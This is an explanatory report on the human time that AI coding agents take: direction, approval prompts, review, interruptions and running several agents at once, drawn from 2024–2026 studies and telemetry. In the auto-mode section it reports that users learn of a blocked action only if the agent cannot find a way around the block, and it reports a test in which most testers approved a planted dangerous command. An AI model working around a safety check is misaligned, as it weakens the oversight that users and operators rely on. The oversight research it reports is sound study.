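# How much human time AI agents take to direct and review: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

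## Where the human time goes, and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task a person has given it, for example by running code, editing files or searching. Software development is the largest field of use, accounting for nearly half of the tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

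Much of the human time that AI agents take goes into telling the agent what to do, answering its questions, reading its output and correcting its mistakes. Delegation saves time only if these tasks take less in total than the unaided time, meaning the time the same person would have needed without AI.

### One task from request to merge

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a small, ordinary task from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences mishandled repeated punctuation. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned one sentence and then the two extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. A written report of such a fault, or a request for a new feature, is called an issue. A developer in the study fixed this one by hand because a simulated coin flip had ruled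 out using AI. With an agent, the repair would go roughly like this.

The developer opens a session, one continuous piece of work with the agent, and types a request that describes the fault and asks for new tests. The agent reads the function, rewrites it, runs the tests and stops. The agent's work between two human inputs is a turn. The developer looks over the changed lines, notices that no test covers a mixture such as "?!?!", and types a second request, which starts another turn. Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions by the agent in each. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

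The next step is a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code base. Another contributor reads and tests the change, checking its correctness, performance and fit with the project's style, and may ask for alterations. Once the developer has dealt with the comments, a maintainer merges the change, or accepts it into the code. Some projects merge without any review. A background agent works without a person following along and reports back when it finishes or gets stuck, so the developer may do nothing between the first request and the finished pull request.

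### Seven stages of supervision

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what people do around such a task. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers each work for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual agent and thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise. From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers derived seven stages, listed below with the kind of time each one takes.

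| Stage | What the person does | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and what counts as success, often over several rounds with the agent | Direction |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes, and sometimes adds a prompt without stopping it | Direction |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and turns to something else | Waiting, if the person cannot put the time to use |
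| Review | Reads the changed lines, runs tests, tries the feature | Review |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct after a review has found a fault | Repair |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code directly, usually because that is quicker than another prompt | Repair |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that the agent will read in later tasks | An investment in later tasks |

The stages form loops. After sending a correcting prompt, the developer goes back to monitoring or waiting and then reviews again. After a manual fix, the developer goes straight back to review. If the developer finds a fundamental problem while monitoring, they stop the agent and plan again.

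In *Automation*, Sheridan had divided the supervision of automatic machines into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. Park and colleagues include the first round of programming in planning, since an agent can act on a plan in plain language. They also separate review from monitoring, make waiting its own stage, and turn the supervisor's learning into written files for the agent.

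The study describes where the time goes but doesn't measure how many minutes each activity takes. Its forty-minute tasks leave out projects that run for days, and the researchers showed participants Sheridan's scheme before asking for diagrams, which may have shaped what people drew. The distinction between waiting and monitoring still looks solid because participants insisted on it themselves, and one said he spent the waiting time on other work or on YouTube.

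### The time balance

The costs combine into a simple sum:

Expected human time = D + W + R + (1 − p)F

D is direction time, and W is waiting time that the person cannot use for anything else. R is review time, p is the chance that the person accepts the output, and F is the repair time if they reject it.

For example, suppose a task would take a developer 120 minutes unaided. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes on direction, 5 waiting and 25 on review. The output is acceptable seven times in ten. Otherwise the developer discards it and does the whole task by hand, so F is 120. The expected time is 10 + 5 + 25 + 0.3 × 120, or 76 minutes, a saving of 44. But the actual time is 40 minutes when the output is acceptable and 160 when it is not.

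When F equals the unaided time, delegation saves time on average only if p exceeds (D + W + R) divided by the unaided time, which here is 40/120, or one third. This break-even point depends heavily on F. If a rejected attempt is still a useful start and the developer can finish it in 80 minutes or less, delegation takes no longer on average than unaided work, whatever p is. If the developer spends 40 minutes trying to fix bad code and then starts over, F is 160 minutes and the break-even point rises to one half.

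OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation in *GDPval*, which tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. For a subset of 220 tasks, they calculated expected time as model time plus review time plus (1 − w) times the expert's unaided time, where w is the rate at which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. Unaided time averaged 404 minutes and review 109, so a model's win rate must exceed 27% to offset the review time alone. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, fell below this threshold and made the expert slower (0.87 times the unaided speed), while GPT-5, at 39%, exceeded it and gave a speedup of 1.12.

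The calculation omits the time spent directing the models, because every task came with a finished brief, and this omission makes the models look better. Using the win rate understates their usefulness, because a deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be good enough to use. When other experts graded a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the expected time if the person keeps asking for new attempts instead of stepping in. With unlimited tries, it is the time for one attempt divided by the chance of success. In the software example that is 40/0.7, or about 57 minutes, compared with 76 minutes for a single try. The break-even success rate stays at one third. Below that rate, repeated attempts lose more time than a single try, and GPT-4o's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.46. The calculation assumes that every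 attempt has the same chance of success and takes as long to review. The researchers point out that in practice people improve their prompts and get quicker at checking.

A harder problem with the sum is that R and p are not independent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the probability of detecting an error as dependent on how much effort the worker puts into verification. If a developer skims for 5 minutes and accepts everything, the sum gives an expected time of 20 minutes. But any faults the developer misses will take up somebody's time later, probably recorded under a different task. A high acceptance rate is therefore a good sign only if the review was thorough enough to find the errors.

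### What the instruments record

No single instrument measures every term in the balance, and researchers have not agreed on a common set. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. Time was the most common category, but one study records task completion time in minutes, another as a percentage change and a third as agreement with a statement on a scale. Readers can therefore usually compare the direction of two results but not their size.

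Screen recordings come closest to direct observation. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of them by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, with separate categories for prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. When developers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting. The method takes a lot of work, and the team had 84 hours left to analyse after removing faulty or unsuitable recordings. Developers who could use AI also had more stretches with no visible activity on screen, and the recordings can't show whether they were thinking about the code or taking a break.

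Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover work that leaves no trace on a computer. They are fairly reliable for minutes spent on a single task. On the same set of issues, Becker and colleagues found nearly the same effect of AI from self-reported times (24%) as from the length of the recordings (25%). This agreement would not reveal an error common to both conditions, because it would cancel out in the comparison. People are much worse at judging how much faster AI has made them. They also struggle to log their time when agents run for longer. In its follow-up, METR (2026), the research organisation behind the Becker trial, reported that some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent was running.

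Surveys and logs can also give different results for the same kind of work. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of the developers surveyed said that their coding time had decreased. In the study's code editor logs, however, typing increased by 587 characters among AI users and 75 among non-users, and deletions increased by 102 and 7.6 respectively. More typing does not prove that coding took more hours, but it does suggest that survey answers about "coding time" are a poor substitute for measured time.

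Product telemetry, the usage data that a tool sends back to its maker, covers hundreds of thousands of sessions at little cost, but it times the agent rather than the person. Anthropic measures a turn from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Human time falls partly within that interval, if the person is watching, and partly in the gap before the next prompt. A twenty-minute gap could be careful reading or a lunch break. Telemetry also leaves out review that happens later, in another program or by another person, and Anthropic could not observe whether people went on to use the code or threw it away.

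One way to estimate human time from such logs is to count periods of activity. In an analysis of its own staff's Claude Code transcripts, METR (2026) divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was running several sessions. The method is crude, since a one-word approval adds ten minutes while half an hour of silent reading may add none.

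Pull-request timestamps are public for many projects and precise to the second, but they show when events happened, not how long people worked. Time to merge runs from the opening of a pull request to its acceptance, including nights, weekends and the reviewer's other commitments. It also differs from time to approval, as Wittig and colleagues note, because a merge can come well after the approval. Converting timestamps into working hours requires assumptions. To estimate engineers' effort on the code base of OpenAI's Codex agent, the research group Epoch AI spread the hours for each pull request evenly over the days its contributors had been active, and said that it had no ground truth to check this against.

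Nobody can observe the unaided time for a task that an agent has already done. Researchers can randomize tasks and compare averages, ask people to guess, or have an AI model estimate it from the record of the work. Guesses can be far off, even from an expert working on their own code. The developer who fixed the sentence splitter had forecast that it would take an hour without AI, and it took 24 minutes. If the 120-minute figure in the example above were also too high, and the task would have taken 60 minutes, the break-even point would move from one third to two thirds, and the saving at p = 0.7 would shrink from 44 minutes to 2.

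### Effort, elapsed time and value

Suppose the developer spends 40 minutes getting the sentence splitter fixed, the pull request then sits for two days, and a maintainer reviews it in 15 minutes. The human effort is 55 minutes, and the elapsed time is a little over two days. A faster agent might not reduce either. A second maintainer could cut the elapsed time to an afternoon, but the human effort would still be 55 minutes.

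Results also depend on whose effort a study counts. Becker and colleagues counted the time that the author of a change spent before and after review, but not the reviewer's time. By that measure, a tool that moved work from authors to reviewers would appear to save time. Counts of merged pull requests measure output rather than effort. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's adoption of such tools, reports that earlier studies using subscription or telemetry data to identify AI use found increases in merged pull requests ranging from a few percent to over 60%. Such an increase could reflect less effort per change, longer hours, or the same work split into smaller pieces.

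Value is the hardest of these to measure, because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still splits the day evenly and produces four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so by this measure the gain is 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. METR illustrates this by defining value as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which gives a gain of 41%.

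The gap widens as the speedup grows. When the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the same calculation gives gains of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. An engineer who reports being three times as fast and a manager who sees output worth a little over twice as much could both be right about the same week. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its May survey of AI users, defining value as what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

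## Directing, approving and interrupting a single agent

The largest datasets on agent use count decisions, prompts, approvals and interruptions, but they don't record how long people spend directing an agent. That time has to be estimated from the counts.

### Who decides what

In a June 2026 study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used a language model to list every meaningful decision in each transcript, label it as planning or execution, and attribute it to the user or to Claude. Planning covered the goal, the approach and when the work would count as finished. Execution covered decisions such as which files to edit and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

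In the sentence-splitter repair, the developer would decide that "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" is one sentence and that mixed punctuation such as "?!?!" needs a test, while the agent would choose which lines to change and which commands to run.

These are shares of decisions, not of time. The classifier counts one decision whether the user settled on an approach in ten seconds or after an hour's argument with a colleague. It also misses anything that isn't in the transcript. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They found that oversight often starts before the first prompt, when developers configure what the agent may do.

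Claude also took more actions per prompt when users left more decisions to it. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The overall average was around ten, but about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

The figure of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, from the same study, counts the hours when the program was running. It doesn't show how much of that time the user spent typing or reading, or whether the user was in the room.

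### Reading what comes back

In Anthropic's June data, agents produced an average of 2,400 words of output per prompt. At 238 words a minute, an average speed for adults reading non-fiction silently, a person would need about ten minutes to read that, or forty minutes for the four turns of a typical session. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but the gap is wide enough to show that a person who reads every word can't keep up with the agent.

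People therefore have to choose what to read. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. About 74% of those surveyed said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they checked its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. But 42% said they sometimes skimmed or skipped the reasoning because they were short of time, were tired or had too much to read. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning too closely defeated the purpose of having an agent.

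Skipping most of the output may be sensible, but the user could also miss the line where the agent states a wrong assumption, and then have to spend time fixing the resulting errors.

### Why expert prompts set off longer runs

Anthropic also had the model rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

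This is probably because a precise request leaves the agent with fewer reasons to stop. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. With those rules in the request, the agent can write and test the script in one run. A novice who asks for a script to "check the accounts" has to see a first attempt to find out what the request left out, and then write another prompt each time they find something missing. Experts may also ask for more checks, which require further actions.

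Experts also bring different work to the agent. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 41% more actions and 63% more words over the four steps from novice to expert. Without those controls, experts got 2.4 times the actions and 5.3 times the words that novices did. Most of that raw gap seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use, rather than from how they write a prompt.

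The finding is also partly circular, because the model rated expertise from the same transcripts in which Anthropic counted the actions. A precise instruction raises the rating and probably leads the agent to take more actions. The evidence therefore supports a claim about precise prompts better than one about knowledgeable people.

A longer run doesn't by itself save the expert time, since reading 3,200 words takes over 13 minutes, compared with two and a half for the novice's 600. Expertise has a clearer benefit in how often sessions succeed. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit came with a working knowledge of the subject,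 and deep expertise added little.

### How long a turn lasts, and how much of it is human

Anthropic found in its February 2026 study that the median turn had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months, while the longest turns had grown. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that better models were only part of the cause and that users were also trusting the agent with bigger tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

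Two datasets from outside Anthropic allow a comparison. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from companies, much of it from spring 2026.

| Source | Claude Code use covered | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
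|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive sessions | About 45 seconds | From under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who opted in | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Company telemetry | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

In all three, most turns are very short and a few are very long. The typical lengths differ partly because of how they were measured. Jellyfish Research counts in whole minutes and adds one, so no turn can be shorter than a minute. It also includes idle gaps, so a long turn can contain very little work by the agent or a person. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another did little except run a scheduled check every ten minutes.

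Jellyfish Research also estimated supervision, which it defines as the percentage of a turn's time in which the human is actively involved. Supervision was low (30% or less) in only 9% of the shortest 90% of turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

Some of that contrast comes from the length of the turns. The same minute of human activity is half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a 94-minute turn. The measure also seems to depend on typing, since Jellyfish Research describes low-supervision sessions as those where the human "barely types". If so, a developer who watched the agent for an hour without typing would count as hardly supervising it.

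Jellyfish Research found that long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high supervision. Shorter turns showed no such gap. The type of task could easily explain this correlation. An agent building a new service from a clear specification may write thousands of lines with few questions, while fixing a fault in a payment system may need constant human input and change only ten lines. Jellyfish Research acknowledges that it can't tell whether people stepped in because the agent had gone wrong or because the task required less code. It also can't distinguish an interruption from a message that adds context. An agent that has gone wrong may write more code than one that hasn't, so the roughly twelvefold difference in lines added doesn't show that less supervision produces twelve times as much useful work.

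Its claim that long-running agents are more productive also calls for caution. The longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) per turn as the shortest 90%. But each of those long turns lasted more than an hour and a half, while the median turn lasted one minute, so the long turns may well have produced fewer commits per hour.

### Questions from the agent

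A turn can also end because the agent needs something from the user. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and diagnostic information (21%). It stopped less often to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for credentials or access (12%), or to get approval before acting (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

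Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with users interrupting Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and Claude Code asking for clarification in about 3%. They were surprised that the clarification figure was so far below Anthropic's. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Their example of a clarification is a call to a dedicated question tool, whereas Anthropic had Claude interpret why each turn had stopped. A question typed at the end of an ordinary reply could therefore count in Anthropic's study but not in theirs. The users also differ, since the developers in their data had published their session logs, which typical users hardly ever do.

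Neither count shows whether the agent asked the right questions. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* proposes a better measure, and *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines it as follows:

Value of clarification = expected loss without clarification − cost of clarification

Suppose the agent is unsure how to treat "?!?!" and has a 30% chance of guessing wrong. If a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of the developer's time, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average. A developer who is already at the screen can answer in one minute, so asking saves an average of 5 minutes. But if the developer has moved on to other work and needs 8 minutes to get back into it after answering, asking takes 9 minutes and the agent would do better to guess.

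Agents are not yet good at deciding when to ask the user a question. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests a method for choosing questions, describes agents that ask about things the requirements already settle, and reports that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. The burden that questions place on the user is less well worked out than their benefit. *LHAW* (2026) argues that an agent should ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption, but it measures the benefit per question and leaves the burden on the user for future work.

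Developers have fairly clear preferences about when an agent should check in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to consult them before it touched production code or anything critical or sensitive for security, and 57% wanted it to stop and ask when their instructions were unclear. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed only 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up.

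### What approval prompts cost

Approval requests are a cruder kind of check-in. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's default settings in March 2026 required users to approve every file write and shell command.

Clicking to approve actions takes little time. In a session of four turns with ten actions each, if half of the forty actions needed approval and each approval took five seconds, the total would be 100 seconds. The larger burden is that the developer has to stay close by, because the agent may stop at any moment for permission. Time the developer could have spent on other work becomes waiting time, the W in the time balance. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

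The benefit of this attention is doubtful. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when a request gives them something worth judging.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic tested this more directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than developers on their own machines, and Anthropic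 published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The decline still suggests that people review less carefully as prompts accumulate, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or connecting to an outside service. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care in reviewing code evidently doesn't carry over to approving actions.

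Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. In August the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a classifier checks each action, and the user hears about a blocked action only if Claude can't find a way around the block. For those users, approving individual actions is now a minor part of the time they spend directing agents.

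### Whether experienced users watch instead

People who stop approving each step can either watch the agent or leave it alone. Watching a 45-minute run adds 45 minutes of direction time, while leaving the agent alone adds almost none but may mean a longer review or repair.

In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40% of sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when it matters.

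Surveys give this reading some support. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, usually because it had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could pick several answers, so many presumably do both, depending on the task.

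Interruptions could also have risen without users watching more. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the approval prompt, but an experienced user with automatic approval has to interrupt, so the same objection is counted as an interruption. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The length of turns matters too, because the 5% and 9% are rates per turn. If experienced users' turns contained 1.8 times as many actions, both groups would interrupt at the same rate per action.

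Anthropic's comparison probably also has a selection effect. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted the agent more often than others from their first week.

Users' reasons for interrupting are only partly consistent with close monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, though a user can spot a stalled agent at a glance. In 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

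Baumann and colleagues also found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan and ask to start work, although this action makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls. This further weakens the monitoring interpretation, because the user was responding to a request, much as they would to an approval prompt, rather than catching a mistake in the middle of a run. Most correction came later, when users pushed back on the agent's work. They did so after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted it. The 46% is approximate because the model that labelled the prompts agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 test cases.

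Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it in other ways, and found none. Those developers more often approved actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The researchers didn't test whether these developers watched the output more closely. They list a related hypothesis for later work, that people who watch and interrupt pay less attention to approvals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, quotes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding, usually with three or four sessions open, and checks in when he needs to. He is supervising the sessions to some extent, but he can't watch them all at once.

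This evidence supports only the claim that some experienced users actively monitor the agent some of the time. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. In the other 91% of turns, the telemetry would look the same whether the user followed every command or was away.

Anthropic's records of its own staff come closer to a count of total human input. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. "Interventions" must include more than interruptions, because at four turns a session and a 9% interruption rate, a user would interrupt only about once in three sessions. Staff seem to have spent less time directing each session, but that depends on how long each intervention took. If the average rose from two minutes to a little over three,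 because people had more to read before replying, the total time would not have changed.

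## Running several agents at once

While one agent works, its user can direct another. This can save only waiting time (W in the time balance), because someone still has to write each request and review each result. In the earlier example, the developer spent only 5 of the 40 minutes waiting, so using all of that time for other work would cut the total to 35. Parallel work saves much more time when agents run for a long time and then need little attention.

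### The fan-out model

Robotics researchers turned this ratio into a formula more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to estimate how many robots one person can operate at once, a number they called fan-out. They imagined a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time, N, is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, I, is how long the user then needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up a share I/(N + I) of the user's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

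Fan-out = (N + I)/I = 1 + N/I

Suppose a coding agent can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. One person can keep 3.5 such agents busy, a number called the fan-out. If the person also needs a minute to remember what each agent was doing, each run takes 5 minutes of attention and fan-out falls to 3. If proper review of the output raises that to 15 minutes, fan-out is only 1.7.

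| Agent runs alone (N) | Attention per run (I) | Fan-out | Runs per hour with one agent | Most runs per hour with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 4.3 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.0 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 |

The last column is 60 divided by I, so it doesn't depend on how long the agents run. With 15 minutes of human attention per run, a second agent raises output from 2.4 runs an hour to 4, and a third adds nothing. Each run still takes 15 minutes of attention, however many agents the person uses.

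A high fan-out is therefore a poor goal in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the agent in the first row took 20 minutes to do the same work, fan-out would rise from 3.5 to 6, but the person still couldn't handle more than 15 runs an hour. Longer runs can also require more preparation. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that reasons for itself but takes its orders in formal logic. Writing those orders takes so long that the extra independence is worthless. Writing a very detailed specification for a coding agent could have the same effect.

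### Where coding breaks the model

The formula assumes that the agents are alike and independent, that they never need help at the same time, and that the person notices at once when one does. It also treats interaction time (I) as fixed, which Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubted. They divided interaction into choosing which robot to help, getting back into its context, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into a command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. They thought getting back into context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

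Neglect time (N) depends on the user as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by giving simulated robots a goal and timing them until they reached it or got stuck. These times were much longer than the neglect times in actual use, because people redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end and set short goals when they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. A coding agent that can run for 45 minutes has an N of only five minutes if its user checks on it that often.

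In one drone experiment, most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed a problem. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones through two half-hour missions. A drone waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, 35 seconds when it had to queue behind another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier missions and 72% in the busier ones. Cummings and Mitchell added the queueing and noticing delays to I in the formula, which lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display the operators used. Only three people tried each display, so the exact percentages mean little.

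Their correction probably overstates the loss for coding. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question simply waits, whereas a neglected drone may fly into a threat. The wait adds to the elapsed time but takes no human effort, except that the user may need longer to remember the task. Neglect is worse when the agent carries on in the wrong direction. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that closes in on its target at full speed while entering a cul-de-sac. When a coding agent makes this kind of mistake, the user has to spend time later repairing the work.

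People also can't work at full capacity for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the first row of the table, two agents would keep a person busy 57% of the time, and three would take 86%. If the 70% threshold for drone operators also holds for developers, the practical limit in that row is two agents rather than 3.5.

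Finally, coding tasks often depend on each other. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may need what the other is still writing. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar limit, task saturation, which occurs when robots get in each other's way or outnumber the targets. Coding agents reach this limit even when they aren't waiting for a human. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared concurrent and sequential work by three coding agents over 2,124 runs. Letting an agent delegate parts of its task to parallel sub-agents increased the amount of text the models processed, while the effect on success varied by tool and task. Some failures came from shared files and from merging the sub-agents' work.

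### How many agents people actually run

Most people run only one or two agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of Claude Code telemetry, covering over seven million minutes of activity. At their peak, 84% of users had one or two agents active, 11.4% had three and 4.7% had four or more. Only 6.1% of active time involved more than one agent. Even users who had reached four or more spent over 80% of their active time on a single agent.

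Jellyfish Research's main explanation is that users have limited attention. It argues that a user who opens more terminals has to prompt one agent, wait, then switch to the next and prompt again, so the agents end up working one at a time. It also mentions inexperience, budgets and missing infrastructure, and acknowledges that its data can't show which explanation is right.

The data on light users make the 84% much less impressive. The median user who never ran more than one agent at a time was active for 0.7 hours in the month and saved no changes to a code base, while the median user who reached four or more was active for 32.5 hours. Someone who uses a tool so briefly is unlikely to have reached the limits of their attention. The difference in hours also undermines the finding that people who run several agents are more productive per hour, since the comparison is largely between regular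 developers and people who barely used the product.

Short turns could explain much of the rest. If an agent works for 45 seconds, Anthropic's median turn, and the user takes a minute to read the result and reply, fan-out is 1.75. A person could alternate between two such sessions all day, but both agents would seldom be working at the same time. The 6.1% therefore probably understates how often people have several tasks in progress. It also leaves out sub-agents within a session and any agents from other vendors.

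In the 2.5% of companies where the typical user's peak was above six agents, people spent only 14% of their active time with more than one agent working. They were active on 21 days of the month, compared with 5 in the least advanced companies. They had evidently learned to run many agents and could pay for them, so budget and inexperience don't explain the whole pattern.

OpenAI provides better evidence for an attention limit. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that most engineers there could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at a time. With more than that, they became less productive as they forgot which session was doing what and jumped between terminals to get stalled agents moving. This is the engineers' own impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the worked cases well. It also suggests that the limit is real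 and that most of Jellyfish Research's users were still below it.

Having to review agents' work limits some developers further. Gergely's *New trend*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who starts research and maintenance tasks in parallel but can review and land only one significant change at a time. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, told the newsletter that he ran parallel agents less than he used to because "it's only so much my mind can review".

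### ParallelPilot

If part of the problem is keeping track of the agents, a better interface should help. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *ParallelPilot*. They first interviewed 14 developers from their own organisation who regularly ran more than two sessions at once. Half were doctoral interns. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with parallel sessions and 49% with a single session. The most common number of simultaneous sessions was three.

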